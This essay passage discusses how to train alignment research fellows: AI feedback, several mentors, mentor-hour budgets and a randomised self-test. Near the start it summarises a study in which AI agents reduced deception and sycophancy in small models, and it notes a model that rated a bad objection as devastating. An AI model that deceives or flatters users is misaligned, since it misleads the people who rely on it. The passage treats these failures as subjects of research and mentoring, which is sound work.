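AI does much better when it can test its ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* summarises a study, reported by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in August 2026, in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small AI models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, looked at its scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for six experienced researchers.

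The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their methods after seeing results, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception. Anthropic therefore does not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents may have started with no better taste than the humans, but they had the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary.

For a training programme, this suggests using AI mainly for help that a fellow can check. If a model offers a counterexample to her definition, she can test it without relying on the model's judgment. The same goes for finding earlier papers or a gap in a proof. She should give much less weight to its opinion of which project to pursue. Even its verdicts on arguments can mislead a beginner. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia 0.9 out of 1 and argued at length that it was devastating.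 Newer models are better at this, but a beginner will find their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers that people published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in their chance of success. These results suggest that researchers should keep practising how to turn a promising direction into a workable plan. Judging whether a formal definition captures what people meant by a concept is also worth practising, because no proof can establish that.

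These skills may not stay scarce for long. Models' scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to approach the ceiling for rating objections within about a year. But if AI produces far more arguments about safety than people can, researchers will need good judgement to decide which to rely on.

### Five choices in designing a programme

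Mentors should probably state their criteria. The evidence for this all comes from other subjects, where better descriptions of expertise have improved training and Oxford students struggled with standards that their tutors left implicit. Cooper and colleagues' raters had a written rubric covering, for instance, how central an objection's target is and how much of the text is beside the point. Fellows may write to satisfy the rubric and drop odd ideas that it doesn't reward. Words like "central" also need examples, which Sadler's exercise of ranking objections could supply.

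The evidence partly supports asking fellows to write every week and defend their work aloud. The Princeton students who wrote regularly and got detailed comments improved at logical reasoning. The case for the spoken defence is extrapolated, because VanLehn's physics students usually learned as much from reading an explanation as from talking to a tutor. But a fellow with a new argument has no ready-made explanation to read, and a conversation also shows whether she or an AI system did the thinking. The strongest objection to weekly deadlines is that they favour ideas someone can finish within a week, and the idea of surrogate goals took far longer to develop. A programme could ask for two pages a week on other people's arguments during the first month, then let fellows write less often about their own.

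The case for giving each fellow several mentors who disagree is extrapolated from the evidence. The low agreement among the TASTE researchers is good evidence that one mentor's verdict on a project is a poor guide to what other experts would think, but it doesn't show that fellows develop better judgement by hearing several verdicts. A beginner may side with the more confident mentor, or lose weeks switching between projects. It would probably help if the mentors wrote down their verdicts separately and then worked out whether they disagreed about a fact, a forecast or how much something matters. They should also have different backgrounds, since two mentors who learned from the same person may share a blind spot.

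The case for having senior fellows guide junior ones is stronger for some skills than for others. Postdocs seemed to help biology students learn to design and write up research, and students at the Dutch business school taught a fixed syllabus as well as professors did. So there is some evidence that senior fellows could help with unclear writing, missing literature and obvious counterexamples. We would be extrapolating to suppose that they can teach research taste, especially since they may be only a few months ahead of the junior fellows. The mentor should therefore lead the discussions about which questions are worth the time.

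Letting fellows choose their own topics has the weakest support. The most successful protégés tended to work on different topics from their supervisors, but their success may have led to their independence. Free choice also failed to produce radically new agendas at Refine. Yet a fellow who always works on her mentor's questions gets no practice in choosing her own, which is what research taste is for. Scaffolding and fading suggest a compromise. The mentor offers five questions, and the fellow picks one and writes down her reasons before hearing which the mentor would have picked. For her next project, she comes up with the questions herself. This too is extrapolated, since nobody has compared it with assigning topics.

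### Does apprenticeship pass on a mentor's mistakes?

If mentors can't find out when they are wrong, fellows may inherit their mistakes and later teach them to their own fellows. The field may also become narrower without anyone noticing. Suppose a mentor wrongly believes that a line of research is hopeless, and twelve of her former fellows say the same. A newcomer who asks around will hear thirteen people agree, but if the twelve are only repeating what the mentor taught them, their agreement adds no evidence.

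Defenders of apprenticeship can point out that people without mentors also make mistakes, including some that a mentor would have caught early. Refine's participants, for example, were slow to understand the alignment problem. Students can also keep using a mentor's methods after they stop sharing her opinions, as Moore expected at Oxford.

Fellows can also follow a mentor's advice about what to do while keeping their own beliefs. A beginner might sensibly spend ten weeks on a project because her mentor recommends it, while writing down that she gives it only a 20 per cent chance of producing anything useful. If the mentor then offers an argument that changes her mind, she has learned something. If she changes her estimate only because the mentor is experienced, she should say so when others ask for her view, so that they don't count it as an independent opinion.

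This is difficult in practice because the same mentor may write the fellow's reference. Programmes could have someone else assess fellows' work, and could ask every fellow to write the best case against one of the mentor's published claims. Nobody seems to have tested whether either measure makes fellows more independent.

Replacing human mentors with AI would not necessarily broaden the range of approaches in the field. Of the methods that Anthropic's agents proposed for sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same published technique. If every fellow in every programme consulted the same model, they could all acquire the same prejudice, whereas a human mentor can pass one on to only a dozen or so fellows at a time.

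### How many mentor hours would twelve fellows need?

Suppose twelve fellows attend a ten-week programme and each writes a short paper every week. A mentor takes half an hour to read a paper and an hour to discuss it. If she meets the fellows one at a time, she needs 12 × 1.5 = 18 hours a week. If she meets them in pairs for an hour per pair, she needs 12 hours a week, six for reading the twelve papers and six for the meetings.

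In the third arrangement, suppose three of the twelve are senior fellows, and each guides three of the other nine. Each week, the mentor spends 4.5 hours reading the senior fellows' papers and meeting each of them alone, and she runs a two-hour seminar for everyone. Each senior fellow also spends 4.5 hours a week reading their junior fellows' papers and meeting them one at a time.

| Arrangement | Mentor's hours per week | Mentor's hours in ten weeks | Senior fellows' hours in ten weeks |
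|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 18 | 180 | 0 |
| In pairs | 12 | 120 | 0 |
| Through three senior fellows | 6.5 | 65 | 135 |

Using senior fellows cuts the mentor's time by almost two-thirds but raises the total time from 180 hours to 200. The senior fellows do most of the teaching, which takes each of them about a ninth of a 40-hour week. That may be worth it, since they will need to know how to mentor if the field is to grow.

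The larger drawback is that the mentor now sees the junior fellows' work only in the seminar, so a senior fellow's misunderstanding could spread to three other people. She could guard against this by reading three junior papers a week, which would cover all nine junior fellows every three weeks and bring her total to 80 hours. A second mentor could read one paper by each of the twelve fellows every other week and write a separate verdict, which would take another 30 hours.

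Meeting fellows in pairs is a reasonable default if the mentor can spare the time. Each fellow has half as long to talk about her own paper, but she also has to assess someone else's, and Chi's research suggests that students can learn a lot from watching another student's tutorial if they discuss it. If a programme has about one mentor for each fellow, as MATS had in summer 2026, meeting fellows one at a time takes each mentor less than two hours a week, so there is little reason to save mentors' time.

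### A test that a programme could run on itself

A programme with twelve fellows could test their judgement with little effort. The organisers choose four short papers that none of the fellows has read. Each fellow writes the strongest objection she can to each of two papers in the first week and to each of the other two in the last week, with an hour per objection and no AI. Half of the fellows start with one pair and half with the other, in case one pair is easier. Three researchers who don't mentor these fellows then score all 48 objections without knowing who wrote them or when. At least one of the three should come from outside the field, because the others may share the mentors' assumptions.

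Cooper and colleagues' raters took about 5 to 15 minutes per objection when the texts were short. At ten minutes each, the scoring would take the three researchers a total of 24 hours. A word limit is important because raters might come to reward length, since the long objections that the researchers wrote themselves in Cooper and colleagues' collection were almost always strong.

The three should score alone first, say how confident they are, then discuss their largest disagreements and revise their scores, as the TASTE researchers did. The organisers should keep the original scores. If those scores agree no better than chance, the organisers have no usable measure of judgement and can't claim that the programme improved it.

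The programme needs random assignment to show what caused any improvement in scores by the last week. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on the same programming task, and a lottery decided which of two AI models each of them used. A mentoring programme could use a lottery in the same way to decide which six fellows defend their weekly papers aloud and which six get written comments.

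The sample-size formula implies that with six fellows in each group, the programme could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.6 standard deviations. After four cohorts it could detect an effect as small as 0.8, or 0.57 if first-week scores predicted half of the variation in last-week scores. A programme with 120 fellows could detect an effect of 0.51 in a single summer, or 0.36 if first-week scores were equally predictive. These figures assume that fellows' results are independent, so each mentor should have fellows in both groups.

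The organisers could also have the mentors write objections to the same papers and mix these in with the rest, which would add a few hours of scoring. If the three researchers consistently rank the mentors' objections above the fellows' first attempts, the mentors have a skill worth learning, at least by the standards of other experts. If not, fellows have less reason to copy their mentors' judgement of arguments, and the programme might do better to use the mentors' time for something else.
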